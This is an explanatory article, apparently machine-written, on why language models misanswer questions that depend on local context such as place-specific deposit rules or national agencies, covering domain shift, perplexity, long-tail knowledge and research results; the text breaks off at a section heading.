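# Why language models fail on tasks that depend on local context, and how the domain of their training data shapes performance

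## What the claim says and the terms it uses

A large language model is a computer program that learns patterns from an enormous body of text, called its training data, and uses them to write new text, including answers to questions. One common explanation for the uneven quality of those answers is that a model does best on text and questions like those in its training data, and worse where the right answer depends on a place, institution or community that the data covers thinly. Law and medicine are good fields in which to test this because both depend heavily on local rules and habits.

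Tenants everywhere ask how long a landlord may keep the deposit after they move out, and the answer depends on where they live. California gives the landlord 21 days to return the money or send an itemised list of deductions, according to California Courts' *Guide to security deposits in California*, with extra time for the final receipts if there is a good reason the repairs are unfinished. New York allows 14 days. According to the New York City Rent Guidelines Board's *security deposits* page, some of that protection reached tenants in rent-stabilised apartments only on 15 November 2025, so the answer there has also depended on the type of apartment and the date. In England and Wales, a landlord who lets on an assured shorthold tenancy must put the deposit in an approved scheme and return it within 10 days of the two sides agreeing how much is due, according to the UK government's *Tenancy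 deposit protection*. Scotland and Northern Ireland have separate schemes.

The question does not quite make sense in New South Wales, where tenants pay a "bond" that a state agency, NSW Fair Trading, holds (NSW Government, *Residential rental bonds*). The tenant claims the money back, and the landlord has up to 14 days to accept or dispute the claim (NSW Government, *Getting your bond back at the end of a tenancy*).

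The answer "21 days" is correct in California but wrong in Manhattan. To answer correctly, a model needs the tenant's location, the type of tenancy and the date, which the question leaves out. It also needs the current rule for that combination, either from its training or from a document supplied with the question. For a tenant in Sydney, it has to correct the question before answering it.

Facts like these are part of *local context*, which means the facts, rules, wording or practices that hold in a particular place, institution or community and determine the right answer there. A hospital has local context, as a state does, because its doctors have their own abbreviations, list of stocked drugs and rules about whom to call at night.

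### How a model comes to have an answer

Before training, software splits every document into tokens, which are short pieces of text such as words or fragments of words. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026), a paper about where models' statements about themselves come from, says that models are usually trained on hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens from books, code repositories, web pages and archives.

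The model then works through this text one position at a time, using the tokens so far to assign a probability to every token that could come next. The training software adjusts the model's internal numbers, its *weights*, so that the token that did come next would get a slightly higher probability another time. After the words "the landlord must return the deposit within 21", a trained model puts nearly all its probability on "days". If the sentence stops at "within", the probability spreads over 10, 14, 21, 30 and other numbers, roughly in line with how often each followed similar words in the training text.

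Multiplying these probabilities together gives a probability for a whole document:

$$P(w_1,\dots,w_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})$$

where $w_i$ is the token at position $i$. A language model is therefore a probability distribution over texts, and training pushes it towards the distribution that the training text came from. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, treat the whole stage as an instance of density estimation, the statistician's name for fitting a distribution to a sample. Nothing in the procedure checks whether a sentence is true, let alone where it is true.

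This first and largest stage is *pretraining*. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a "base model" with broad knowledge but no specific task. Developers then train the model further on much less data. One method, *fine-tuning*, uses examples of the task the model will perform, such as questions paired with good answers, and changes the weights again. Developers also reward outputs that people prefer and penalise those they dislike, which turns a text predictor into a model that answers politely.

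A *prompt* is the text the model receives when someone uses it, including the user's question and any accompanying instructions or documents. It affects the answer without changing the model's weights. In *retrieval*, software finds relevant documents, such as the current text of a housing statute, and adds them to the prompt. Developers use retrieval partly to keep a model up to date without repeating pretraining. The model can therefore get the New York deposit rule from its weights or from the prompt, and much of the later discussion depends on which of these sources is available.

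### Domains, and what it means for them to shift

A *domain* is a body of text with its own vocabulary, topics and conventions. *Don't Stop Pretraining* (Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) gives the usual technical definition, "a distribution over language characterizing a given topic or genre". Such a distribution assigns a probability to every possible sentence. For example, "the appeal is dismissed" is fairly probable in court opinions but has almost no probability in hospital notes.

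Researchers disagree about what separates one domain from another. *Defining Boundaries* (2024), a study of machine translation, reports that some researchers equate a domain with the source of a text, while others combine source with topic and genre. *Can Humans Identify Domains?* (2024) finds that in practice the largest effects come from genre, topic or a mixture of the two. The definition matters particularly in medicine. *Unsupervised Domain Clusters in Pretrained Language Models* (Aharoni and Goldberg, 2020) points out that people use "medical text" for both research papers and conversations between doctors and patients, which have little in common as writing. Even a model trained on every medical journal may therefore handle those conversations poorly.

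Domains also overlap. Gururangan and colleagues compared the 10,000 most frequent words in Amazon reviews with those in news articles and found that the two lists shared 40% of their words. Still, domains reflect differences in the text itself, not just labels that researchers impose. Aharoni and Goldberg took 10,000 sentences from five sources, including European Union legislation and documents from the European Medicines Agency, and grouped them using only the internal representations of BERT, an early language model. The groups matched the original sources for about 88% of the sentences. Some of the mismatches were sensible, such as the phrase "Viruses and virus-like organisms", which came from the legislation but was grouped with the medical sentences.

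*Distribution shift* is a difference between the text a model learned from and the text it meets in use. Michel (2021), in *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing*, writes $p$ for the training distribution and $q$ for the one in use, and concedes that "$q$ differs from $p$" is too broad to be much help by itself. (Reversing every correct answer in a yes-or-no task would count.) It helps to split the distribution in two. Let $x$ be the input and $y$ the right output, so that

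$$p(x,y)=p(x)\,p(y\mid x).$$

When only $p(x)$ changes, people ask different questions or word them differently, but the right answer to each question stays the same. Michel calls this covariate shift. When $p(y\mid x)$ changes, the same question now has a different right answer. This is concept shift, and Michel cites an older suggestion that it comes from some "unknown context" that the input does not reveal.

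The deposit question fits that description exactly. Write $c$ for the place the tenant has in mind. Then

$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_{c}p(c\mid x)\,p(y\mid x,c),$$

which is to say that the answer to the bare question is a blend of local answers, weighted by how often each place lies behind the question in the training text. Move the model to a city where the weights ought to be different and the blend is wrong, even if every local answer inside it is right. Put the name of the city into $x$ and the blend collapses to a single term. The model then only needs to have that term right.

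### Three things people call "context"

The word "context" has two senses in this area, which causes much confusion. Local context, as defined above, consists of facts about the world, such as the tenant being in Sydney, whether or not anyone mentions them. Engineers, however, often use "context" for everything in the prompt, and say a model has a long context when it can take in a whole book at once. Such a model can still have no local context if nobody has told it where the tenant lives.

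Linguists use "context" to mean the neighbouring words that determine what an expression means. "You may leave" normally gives permission and "it may rain" reports a possibility, and the words around "may" distinguish the two meanings. *Modal Sense Disambiguation in Language Models* (2026) tests models on this distinction.

Place can also affect how people use language. *On the Universality of Deep Contextual Language Models* (Bhatt, Goyal and colleagues, 2021) lists seven dimensions that a truly universal model would have to cover, including geography, domain and time period. Under geography, it discusses dialect, such as "wicked" meaning "evil" in one region and "very" in another. A model could handle these differences in how people write perfectly and still get local facts wrong, such as a limit that is 14 days in one state and 21 days in another.

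### A weak claim and a strong one

The explanation at the start comes in two versions, and people slide between them.

The weak form of the claim is that, other things being equal, a model performs worse the less a task resembles its training data. The condition matters because a model can fail a hard question in a familiar domain and still answer an easy one in an unfamiliar domain. The strong form is that models perform well only on tasks that resemble their training data. One clear success on a task truly unlike the training data would refute the strong form but not the weak form.

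Translation is an unusually clear example of the weak form. Aharoni and Goldberg trained separate German–English translation models on different domains and scored them with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Training text | Score on medical text | Score on legal text |
|---|---|---|
| Medical only | 56.5 | 18.3 |
| Legal only | 21.7 | 59.0 |
| All five domains | 53.3 | 57.2 |

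Each specialist model does far worse on the other's material. The model trained on everything, in the last row, comes within a few points of both specialists and is closer to a modern general-purpose model, which has seen a great deal of both law and medicine. The models tested were small and had no other training data, so the size of the drop should not be applied to current systems, though the direction probably can be.

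Better evidence comes from modern models. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), a paper from a team at Apple, describes more than 500 models trained on different selections from the same pools of web text, each made up of the documents most similar to the questions in particular tests. A model trained on text chosen to resemble a trivia test scored 48.8% on that test, while one trained on text chosen to resemble a test about how everyday scenes continue scored 15.6% on the same trivia test. This result illustrates the weak form of the claim, with the experimenters controlling which test the training text resembled.

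The same study also provides less decisive evidence against the strong form. When the team chose training text to resemble 39 of the tests, the model averaged 65.0% on the ten others. It averaged 66.5% when they chose text to resemble those ten, and 63.3% when they did not select text at all. So a good part of what a model gains from text chosen for one set of tasks carries over to another. A defender of the strong form can fairly reply that all 49 tests are English-language exams of a broadly similar kind.

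The strong form is weak because "resemblance" is vague. In a trillion tokens, one can find something that resembles almost any success. Unless someone defines a measure of resemblance in advance, no result can count against the strong form. High exam scores don't settle the question either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says leading systems score above 90% on undergraduate-level questions in subjects from chemistry to law, but the web has plenty of undergraduate material on both. The report also finds that the same systems do worse in languages less common in their training data, as the weak form predicts.

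Performance also depends on factors other than how closely the training data resembles the test data. In the test on words like "may", a small model trained on speech to children did slightly better on "may" in a test set from another source (86%) than in speech to children (82%), but for "must" it did better in speech to children. *Modal Sense Disambiguation in Language Models* attributes more of the difference between its small and large models to size than to training domain.

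### Three ways to get a local question wrong

People apply the claim to at least three different failures.

One kind of failure comes from unfamiliar wording. A tenant in Sydney asks about a "bond", meaning a rental deposit, but in most American text the word means bail or a kind of debt. A doctor writes "c/o SOBOE, ?PE, CTPA neg", meaning that the patient complains of breathlessness on exertion, the doctor suspected a clot in the lung, and the scan found none. Medical training data drawn mostly from journals contains few lines like that. This is covariate shift, a change in $p(x)$, and it is the failure best described in terms of domains.

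A model can also fail because it lacks a fact. If its training text ends in mid-2025, it cannot have learned from that text that New York's deposit protections reached rent-stabilised tenants that November. In a hospital, the best first antibiotic for a kidney infection depends partly on which drugs the local bacteria resist, and the hospital may keep its resistance data on an internal network that web crawlers don't reach. In such cases the wording is ordinary, but the model lacks the term $p(y\mid x,c)$. It will often answer anyway. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in a training text appear exactly once, a base model should be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. They argue that later training does little to discourage guessing because most tests give no credit for "I don't know".

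In the remaining kind of failure, the model applies a fact it has learned to the wrong place. Asked about the deadline for returning a deposit "in New York", a model gives 14 days, but when a tenant in Brooklyn leaves out the state, it gives 21. Similarly, a woman in England who asks when breast screening begins gets the American starting age, although the model gives the English one when she names her country. Both questions could have come from the training data, so a measure of resemblance to that data based only on wording would rate them as safe.

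These failures can look identical, since all of them may produce the same confident "21 days". Changing the question helps to tell them apart. If replacing "bond" with "deposit" corrects the answer, the wording caused the error. If naming the state corrects it, the model had learned the right fact but used the wrong one instead. If only pasting in the rule itself works, the model probably never learned the rule.

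## How to measure the distance between training text and a task

Testing whether models do worse on unfamiliar text requires a measure of familiarity. Some measures count the words or phrases that two bodies of text share. Others run a trained model over the new text and record how well it predicts each word. The two approaches can give different results for the same text, and neither reliably predicts how well a model will answer questions.

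### Counting shared words and phrases

The simplest measure is vocabulary overlap, the share of frequent words that two bodies of text have in common. Gururangan and colleagues used it, leaving out very common words such as "the", to find out which domains were unlike the 160 gigabytes of English text used to train RoBERTa, a 2019 language model. That text was not public, so they sampled books, stories, Wikipedia and news instead. The sample shared many words with news articles and Amazon reviews, and far fewer with papers in biomedicine and computer science.

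Vocabulary overlap is quick to calculate, but it counts a word as shared even when two communities use it differently. "Discharge" is common in both hospital notes and bankruptcy rulings. In the notes it usually means sending a patient home, and in the rulings it means cancelling a debt.

Counting phrases helps with this. An *n-gram* is a run of $n$ consecutive words, so "discharge summary" is a 2-gram, or bigram. That bigram is common in hospital notes and rare in bankruptcy rulings. Longer n-grams are more specific, but they soon become so rare that two texts on the same subject may share none. Counting n-grams also doesn't measure whether two texts agree. "A New York landlord has 14 days" and "a New York landlord has 21 days" contradict each other but differ by only one word.

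### Cross-entropy and perplexity

The other approach uses the model's own predictions. Let $p(w)$ be how often word $w$ really comes next in the new text, and $q(w)$ the probability the model gives it. (Michel's $p$ and $q$, in the previous section, stood for the training text and the text in use.) The *cross-entropy* is the model's average surprise, in bits:

$$H(p,q)=-\sum_w p(w)\log_2 q(w)=H(p)+\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$$

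The loss on a word is 1 bit if the model gave it a probability of one half, and 3 bits if the model gave it one eighth. The entropy, $H(p)$, is the average loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because the text itself varies. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$, is the extra average loss that results when the model's probabilities, $q$, differ from those of the text, $p$. It is zero only when the two match.

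Suppose that in hospital text the word after "discharge" is "patient" 80% of the time and "debt" 20% of the time, while a model trained mostly on law expects 10% and 90%. (Real text has many more possibilities.) Then

$$H(p,q)=0.8\log_2\tfrac{1}{0.1}+0.2\log_2\tfrac{1}{0.9}\approx 2.69$$

$$H(p)=0.8\log_2\tfrac{1}{0.8}+0.2\log_2\tfrac{1}{0.2}\approx 0.72$$

The loss from the mismatch is therefore about 1.97 bits. Almost all of it comes from "patient", to which the model gave a probability of only 10%. An untrained model that gave each word 50% would lose only 1 bit, so legal training is worse than no training for predicting this word.

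A model trained on equal amounts of both kinds of text would assign probabilities of 45% and 55%, giving a loss of 1.09 bits. In practice its loss should be lower, because the earlier words in a note ("admitted with chest pain") show that the text is medical. "Distance" is a slightly loose word here, since the added loss depends on which text the model learned from and which it is tested on. If a model with the hospital text's probabilities were tested on the legal text, the mismatch would add 1.65 bits, not 1.97.

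*Perplexity* is 2 raised to the power of the cross-entropy. The perplexity here is about 6.4, so the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 6.4 equally likely words. For a whole document, researchers average the cross-entropy over all the tokens before raising 2 to the power of that average, which they often call the model's *loss*.

Nobody knows $H(p)$ for real text, so high perplexity may mean either that a text is unfamiliar to the model or that this kind of text is inherently hard to predict. Comparing two models on the same text avoids this problem, because $H(p)$ is the same for both and the difference between their losses is the difference in mismatch.

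### A limit on error in a new domain

A mismatch in text matters to users only if it leads to wrong answers. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how many it can cause. Their setting is simpler than a chatbot. A program learns a yes-or-no rule, such as a spam filter, from labelled examples in one domain (the source), then applies it in another (the target), where it has only unlabelled examples. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every rule $h$ in the set $\mathcal{H}$ that the program chooses from satisfies

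$$\varepsilon_T(h)\le \varepsilon_S(h)+\tfrac12\hat d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}+4\sqrt{\frac{2d\log(2m')+\log(2/\delta)}{m'}}+\lambda$$

The left side is the error rate in the target domain. The first term on the right, $\varepsilon_S(h)$, is the error rate in the source domain, which is 0.05 for a filter that misjudges 5% of its original users' mail.

The next term measures how far the domains differ in ways that matter to these rules. Any two rules from $\mathcal{H}$ disagree on some fraction of source examples and some fraction of target examples. The divergence $\hat d$ is twice the largest gap between those two fractions, over all pairs of rules. It needs no labels, and training a classifier to tell source text from target text gives a rough estimate of it. The estimate is near 0 if the classifier does no better than chance and 2 if it separates them perfectly, in which case the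 whole term is 1.

The square-root term accounts for having only samples of each domain. It shrinks as the number of unlabelled examples, $m'$, grows, and rises with the VC dimension, $d$, which measures how flexible the set of rules is.

The last term, $\lambda$, is the lowest total error, source plus target, that any single rule in $\mathcal{H}$ can achieve. Missing local context can raise it. Suppose the task is to decide whether a landlord who returned a deposit on day 18 was in time, and the question does not name the state. The questions look identical in California and New York, so the divergence is zero. But the right answer is yes in California and no in New York, so any rule that gets one state right gets the other wrong, and $\lambda$ is 1.

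Breitholtz and Johansson (2023) explain in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks* why the bound is of little use as a guide to today's models. Estimating $\lambda$ takes labelled examples from the new domain, which the user lacks. Computing the exact divergence is feasible only for restricted sets of rules, which don't include neural networks. The VC dimension of a neural network also grows with its number of weights. If $d$ were one billion, which is low for a model with a billion weights, the square root alone would exceed 1 with fewer than about 900 billion examples from each domain. The bound would then be uninformative, because an error rate can't exceed 1.

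The divergence term can also make the formula a poor predictor of error. A simple classifier can tell court opinions from hospital notes almost perfectly, so that term alone is close to 1, yet a model may do well on both. The formula gives only an upper limit on error, so a high value doesn't mean the model will fail.

Breitholtz and Johansson reviewed 25 bounds of this type and tested four, on images of handwritten digits and on X-rays. All four allowed error rates above 100%, but some became informative once the researchers used part of the training data to set a better starting point for the calculation. These bounds still relied on the assumption that the same input has the same right answer in both domains, which is false when rules vary from place to place.

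### More training on one domain

In 2020, Gururangan and colleagues tested whether a model trained on broad text still had much to gain from specialised text. They gave RoBERTa *continued pretraining*, meaning further training on unlabelled text from one domain, separately for biomedical papers, computer science papers, news and Amazon reviews. They then fine-tuned the resulting models on two classification tasks per domain.

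RoBERTa learned by filling in hidden words rather than predicting the next one, but lower loss still means better prediction. After the extra training, its loss fell from 1.32 to 0.99 on biomedical papers, from 1.63 to 1.34 on computer science papers and from 2.10 to 1.93 on reviews. It rose slightly, from 1.08 to 1.16, on news, which was already part of RoBERTa's original training.

Reviews are the odd case because they had the highest loss of the four domains even though their vocabulary was close to that of RoBERTa's training text. Much of that loss probably comes from the entropy of reviews rather than from unfamiliarity, since it was still 1.93 after training on nearly 25 million reviews.

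To check that the benefit came from relevant text and not just from more text, the researchers also gave the model extra training on an irrelevant domain, such as Amazon reviews for the biomedical tasks. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine the share of correct items the model finds with the share of its answers that are correct, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Task | No extra training | Relevant text | Irrelevant text |
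|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical: relations between chemicals and proteins | 81.9 | 84.2 | 79.4 |
| Biomedical: roles of sentences in trial abstracts | 87.2 | 87.6 | 86.9 |
| Computer science: purpose of a citation | 63.0 | 75.4 | 66.4 |
| Computer science: relations between terms | 77.3 | 80.8 | 79.2 |
| News: partisan or not | 86.6 | 88.2 | 76.4 |
| News: topic | 93.9 | 93.9 | 93.5 |
| Reviews: helpful or not | 65.1 | 66.5 | 65.1 |
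| Reviews: opinion of a film | 95.0 | 95.4 | 94.1 |

Training on relevant text produced better scores than training on irrelevant text on every task, though often only slightly. The gains were small on the four tasks with at least 18,000 labelled training examples (the second row and the last three). The large drop on partisan news is weak evidence because the test contained only 65 articles and scores varied by about five points between runs. In computer science, even irrelevant text helped slightly.

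A domain label can also be too coarse. After continued pretraining on only the text of the trial-abstract task, RoBERTa scored 80.4 on the chemicals and proteins task, slightly below the 81.9 it scored with no extra training, even though both tasks are biomedical. RoBERTa is tiny by current standards, so these numbers are mainly of historical interest. A later section covers specialised training in law and medicine.

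### A model trained on code, science and law

Because of copyright concerns, Min, Gururangan and colleagues (2023) left most domains out of the training text for *SILO Language Models*. They collected 228 billion tokens of text that was in the public domain or under a permissive licence, most of it code, scientific papers and law.

The experiment used three models with 1.3 billion parameters each. The first was trained only on public-domain text, 86% of it legal. The second added permissively licensed software and related text, which made its training data 59% code and 27% law. The third also added sources that require attribution, including Wikipedia and many more scientific papers. The comparison model was Pythia, which is similar in size but was trained on the Pile, a broader collection with many books and web pages.

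The researchers measured overlap by comparing single words and bigrams in the licensed text with those in a range of test domains. For each test domain, they recorded the overlap with the closest training domain. This overlap averaged 17% for the licensed text and 28% for the Pile's own training text. The researchers then measured perplexity.

| Test text | Public domain only | Plus permissive software | Plus attribution sources | Pythia |
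|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal documents | 5.3 | 5.7 | 6.5 | 5.6 |
| Clinical notes | 22.3 | 19.0 | 15.5 | 13.1 |
| Amazon reviews | 81.1 | 34.8 | 37.0 | 22.9 |
| Average of 14 domains | 29.1 | 17.3 | 16.0 | 11.4 |

The model trained mostly on law has slightly lower perplexity than Pythia on legal documents, but 70% higher perplexity on clinical notes. As the share of law in the training text falls, perplexity rises on legal documents and falls on clinical notes. The law-trained model's perplexity is 5.3 on legal documents and 22.3 on clinical notes, but this gap overstates the effect of training because Pythia's perplexity is also higher on the notes.

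The less a test domain overlapped with the licensed text, the further the model with permissive software fell behind Pythia. The correlation was −0.72, so overlap accounts for roughly half of the variation in that gap. The quantity of training text explains some of the rest. When Min and colleagues removed the source code from that model's training data, its perplexity on philosophy papers rose from 24.2 to 36.4. Code has few phrases in common with philosophy, so the researchers think it helped mainly by making the training set much larger.

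They then gave the same model a *datastore*, a collection of text that it can search while predicting, without changing its weights. The better of two methods finds passages in the datastore that resemble the text so far and blends the words that came next in them with the model's own prediction. With this method, perplexity on clinical notes fell from 19.0 to 6.6, below Pythia's 13.1. Across eight domains largely missing from the training data, average perplexity fell from 19.0 to 12.0, which closed 91% of the gap with Pythia. The other method, which is closer to ordinary retrieval, places the best-matching passage in the prompt and closed only 27% of the gap.

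These conditions favoured the model, because each datastore held text from the same source as the test, while Pythia had no datastore. For clinical notes, the model could draw on about 520 million tokens of other notes from the same database. Besides improving perplexity, adding a datastore raised the model's average score on ten classification tasks from 57.0 to 71.1, compared with 70.8 for Pythia.

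### Predicting performance from training data

*Data Similarity is Not Enough to Explain Language Model Performance* (Yauney, Reif and Mimno, 2023) tested whether the distance between a model's training text and a new task predicts the model's score. It used several measures, including n-gram statistics, perplexity and embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning). Across a varied set of multiple-choice tasks, no measure had a statistically significant correlation with accuracy after adjusting for the number of comparisons. The measures did not significantly correlate with each other either. The paper also re-examined the data from Gururangan and colleagues and found that vocabulary overlap did not predict scores after fine-tuning.

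Task difficulty is a large part of the explanation. Yauney and colleagues asked a model whether posts came from an online forum on bicycles or one on theoretical computer science. This was easy in English. They then asked whether each post was written before or after noon. Accuracy fell to chance, although the text was about as familiar to the model as before.

Similarity did predict performance when the task stayed the same and the language changed. The model did best on the forum question in English, which made up most of its training text, and accuracy tended to decline as more of each post was translated. The largest models in the study had about 7 billion weights, and the study does not claim to disprove the link between similarity and performance in general.

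Difficulty distorts studies of distribution shift in the same way. In *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023) give the example of a model that scores 90 in its own domain and 75 in a new one, where a model trained in the new domain would score 80. Unfamiliarity explains 5 points of the 15-point drop, and harder material explains the other 10. In more than 14,000 comparisons across seven kinds of task, they found that a large drop often reflected a harder domain. Most reports of a model "failing to transfer", say from law to medicine, give only the drop from its score in its original domain, so readers can't separate the two causes.

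A better experiment keeps the test fixed and changes the training text. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, training models from scratch on four collections of web text. They compared each collection with the test using a version of cross-entropy that needs no model, only how often each word appears in the two texts. On each of ten tests, models scored better when the word frequencies in their training text were closer to the test's.

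The collections differed in other ways too, so the researchers also worked within a single collection. They removed the documents that pulled its word frequencies furthest from those of seven chosen tests, then trained new models on the rest. Accuracy on the seven tests rose almost linearly as cross-entropy fell, by about 14 percentage points per bit, though the actual reductions were a fraction of a bit and the gains a few points. Accuracy on four other tests showed no such trend. Leaked test questions explained little of the improvement. In one comparison, 3.4 points of a 4.1-point gain remained after the researchers removed documents that overlapped with the tests.

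This is good evidence that training on text that resembles a test improves scores on it, but it does not show that word frequencies measure familiarity in general. Kim and colleagues found that their word-frequency measure failed to rank the collections correctly on tests of grammar, arithmetic and languages other than English. The measure also ignores which facts appear together.

Loss, which takes word order into account, has predicted test results more reliably when the tests stay the same. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) compares models of different sizes, trained with different methods of stretching a limited supply of text. Their test results fall on a single curve when plotted against loss on held-out text, whatever the size or method. Loss can be less reliable when the task is something other than predicting text. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language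 Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) studies models trained on molecules written as strings of characters. With more training, these models became better at predicting the molecules in the tests, but in some runs their ability to predict the molecules' properties peaked before the end of the first pass through the training data.

Which words the loss covers also matters. For its harder tests, *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* measures loss only on the correct answer, given the question. This is the right choice for local questions, because a model may assign high probability to every word of a question about a deposit in Brooklyn and still put most of its probability on "21" where the answer is "14". However, this method requires someone to know the answer already.

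## Why models give the common answer where a local one is right

A chatbot that tells a tenant in Brooklyn "21 days" may never have learned New York's rule, or it may have learned both rules and assigned a higher probability to California's. A less obvious possibility is that it responded mostly to the question's grammar rather than its meaning.

### Facts that appear on only a few pages

During pretraining, each passage changes the model's weights slightly. If thousands of pages give the same fact in different words, their changes push the weights in roughly the same direction. A fact on three pages gets only three such pushes, and training on everything else can undo them. Most facts about any one town, court or hospital belong to the *long tail*, the many facts that each appear rarely in the training text.

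Kandpal, Deng and colleagues measured the effect in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), using trivia questions such as "In what city was the poet Dante born?" For each question, they counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject and the answer, here Dante and Florence. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters (weights), got 25% of questions right when there were about 10 such documents and more than 55% when there were about 10,000. The counts are rough, because only a third of the 300 documents checked by hand contained enough information to answer the question.

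Rare facts might just make harder questions, but people showed the opposite pattern. With the background text in front of them, they did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. The researchers also trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had originally had many relevant documents. It barely changed on those with few, which the model mostly got wrong anyway. (Deleting the documents removed about 30% of the training text, which probably accounts for a little of the fall.)

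Accuracy rose with model size, but slowly. Extrapolating from the BLOOM models, Kandpal and colleagues estimated that a model would need $10^{18}$ parameters to match people on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, nearly six million times as many as the largest BLOOM had. They didn't expect more web text to help much either, because facts rare in one collection were usually rare in the others.

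That forecast now looks too pessimistic, at least for facts in Wikipedia. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 Wikipedia facts, checking separately whether a model had stored each fact and whether it could recall it. To test storage, they gave the model the passage before the fact, typically about 100 words, and asked for the missing name or date. To test recall, they asked four questions without the passage, two of them in reverse. For example, a model that can name the venue of Oasis's first gig should also be able to name the band that played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

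GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 26–34% of them when they had to answer immediately. Writing out some reasoning first cut the failures to 11–12%. Rarity affected recall much more than storage. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited fifth of pages and 99.5% from the most-visited fifth. It recalled 63.3% of the stored facts from the least-visited pages and 84.6% of those from the most-visited.

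Results for regional facts are much worse. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia, asking each model about each fact eight times in Arabic and eight times in English. It counted a fact as unknown if fewer than a quarter of the answers were right. Depending on the model and language, 67–93% of the facts were unknown. Even among the most popular tenth of the facts, at least 58% were unknown.

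The larger model did better here too, but scores were low. Gemma 4 got 6.5% of the facts right in Arabic with 12 billion parameters and 12.9% with 31 billion. The smaller version scored 9.0% when it reasoned before answering. Models from different companies mostly missed the same facts, and the overlap was somewhat greater than chance would produce, which is consistent with their all learning from similar web text.

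The two studies conflict less than their headline findings suggest. Aijaz and colleagues tested more obscure facts on models weaker than GPT-5. They also never supplied the surrounding passage, so the models may have stored some of the "unknown" facts but been unable to recall them from a plain question. Their strict automatic marking also rejected some correct answers. Still, people usually ask plain questions, so a stored fact doesn't help them if the model can't recall it that way.

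### Several right answers and one winner

A model can also have learned every local answer and still give the wrong one. Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *MAPLE*, use the example "Which agency releases census numbers?" The answer is the Census Bureau in the United States, the Office for National Statistics in Britain and the Kenya National Bureau of Statistics in Kenya. (Even the British answer is a simplification, since Scotland runs its own census.)

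As with the deposit question, the model weights each place's answer by how often the question comes from that place in its training text. Suppose that 70% of the text in which this question comes up is American, 20% is British and 10% is Kenyan, and that the model has learned all three agencies perfectly. It then gives the American answer a probability of 70%, the British answer 20% and the Kenyan answer 10%.

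Suppose the user's message contains a clue, such as a phrase that a Kenyan is five times as likely to write as an American or a Briton. By Bayes' rule, the model should multiply each country's share by the relative likelihood of the clue for that country, then rescale the results so they add up to 100%.

| Country | Share of text | Share × likelihood of clue | Probability after the clue |
|---|---|---|---|
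| United States | 70% | 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 | 50% |
| Britain | 20% | 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 | 14% |
| Kenya | 10% | 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 | 36% |

The American answer is still more probable than the Kenyan one, 50% to 36%, even though the clue points clearly to Kenya. For the Kenyan answer to become the most probable, a Kenyan would have to be more than seven times as likely as an American to give that clue. If the user writes "in Kenya", the other two probabilities should fall to almost zero.

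The software that turns probabilities into text can widen the common answer's lead. If it always picks the most likely answer, the Kenyan user gets the American agency every time instead of half the time. Many systems instead pick at random according to the probabilities, after raising each one to the power $1/T$, where $T$ is a setting called temperature, and rescaling them to add up to 100%. At a temperature of 0.5, probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10% become 91%, 7% and 2%. In practice the software does this for each token rather than for whole answers, but the effect is similar.

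The model is working as trained when it answers "the Census Bureau". If the users came from the three countries in the same proportions as the text, that answer would be right 70% of the time, more often than any other single answer. For a service in Nairobi, it is nearly always wrong.

The 70–20–10 split is invented, but real training text is also uneven. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) reports that country mentions in the training text of OLMo 2, an open model, follow a heavy-tailed distribution, with a few countries appearing very often and most appearing rarely.

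### Clues in the language of the question

The language of a question is a clue to the user's location, but often not a strong enough one. In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, and it answered "orange". When they asked about pumpkins in Japan, it correctly answered "green", so the model already had the local fact.

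They then compared asking multiple-choice questions about local culture in the local language, with no country named, and asking them in English with a sentence such as "I live in Turkey". The models did better when the country was named, by 37 percentage points for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and by 20 points for one with 70 billion. Adding one local word to the question, such as the name of a dish or a currency, greatly reduced the gap. The census example suggests that such a word helps because few people elsewhere would write it.

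Part of the gap may come from the models' weaker command of the local languages. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) covers about 80 models and 13 places. After allowing for this weaker proficiency, it found that asking in the local language usually gave better access to local facts.

Further training can make models favour the American answer more strongly. Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026), in *Location Not Found*, asked 32 models questions such as "What is the legal drinking age?" in 12 languages, without naming a country. In the languages other than English, 50% of the responses included the American answer. Because some countries share answers with the United States, 26% would have included it even without a bias towards the United States. Models trained to follow instructions favoured the American answer more strongly than the base models they came from.

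However, the 50% figure overstates how often users would be misled. In 17.5% of responses, the model gave a correct local answer and added the American one. It gave the American answer instead of the local one in only 6.5%. Instruction-trained models tend to list several answers, usually including the American one.

### When the name of the place has too little effect

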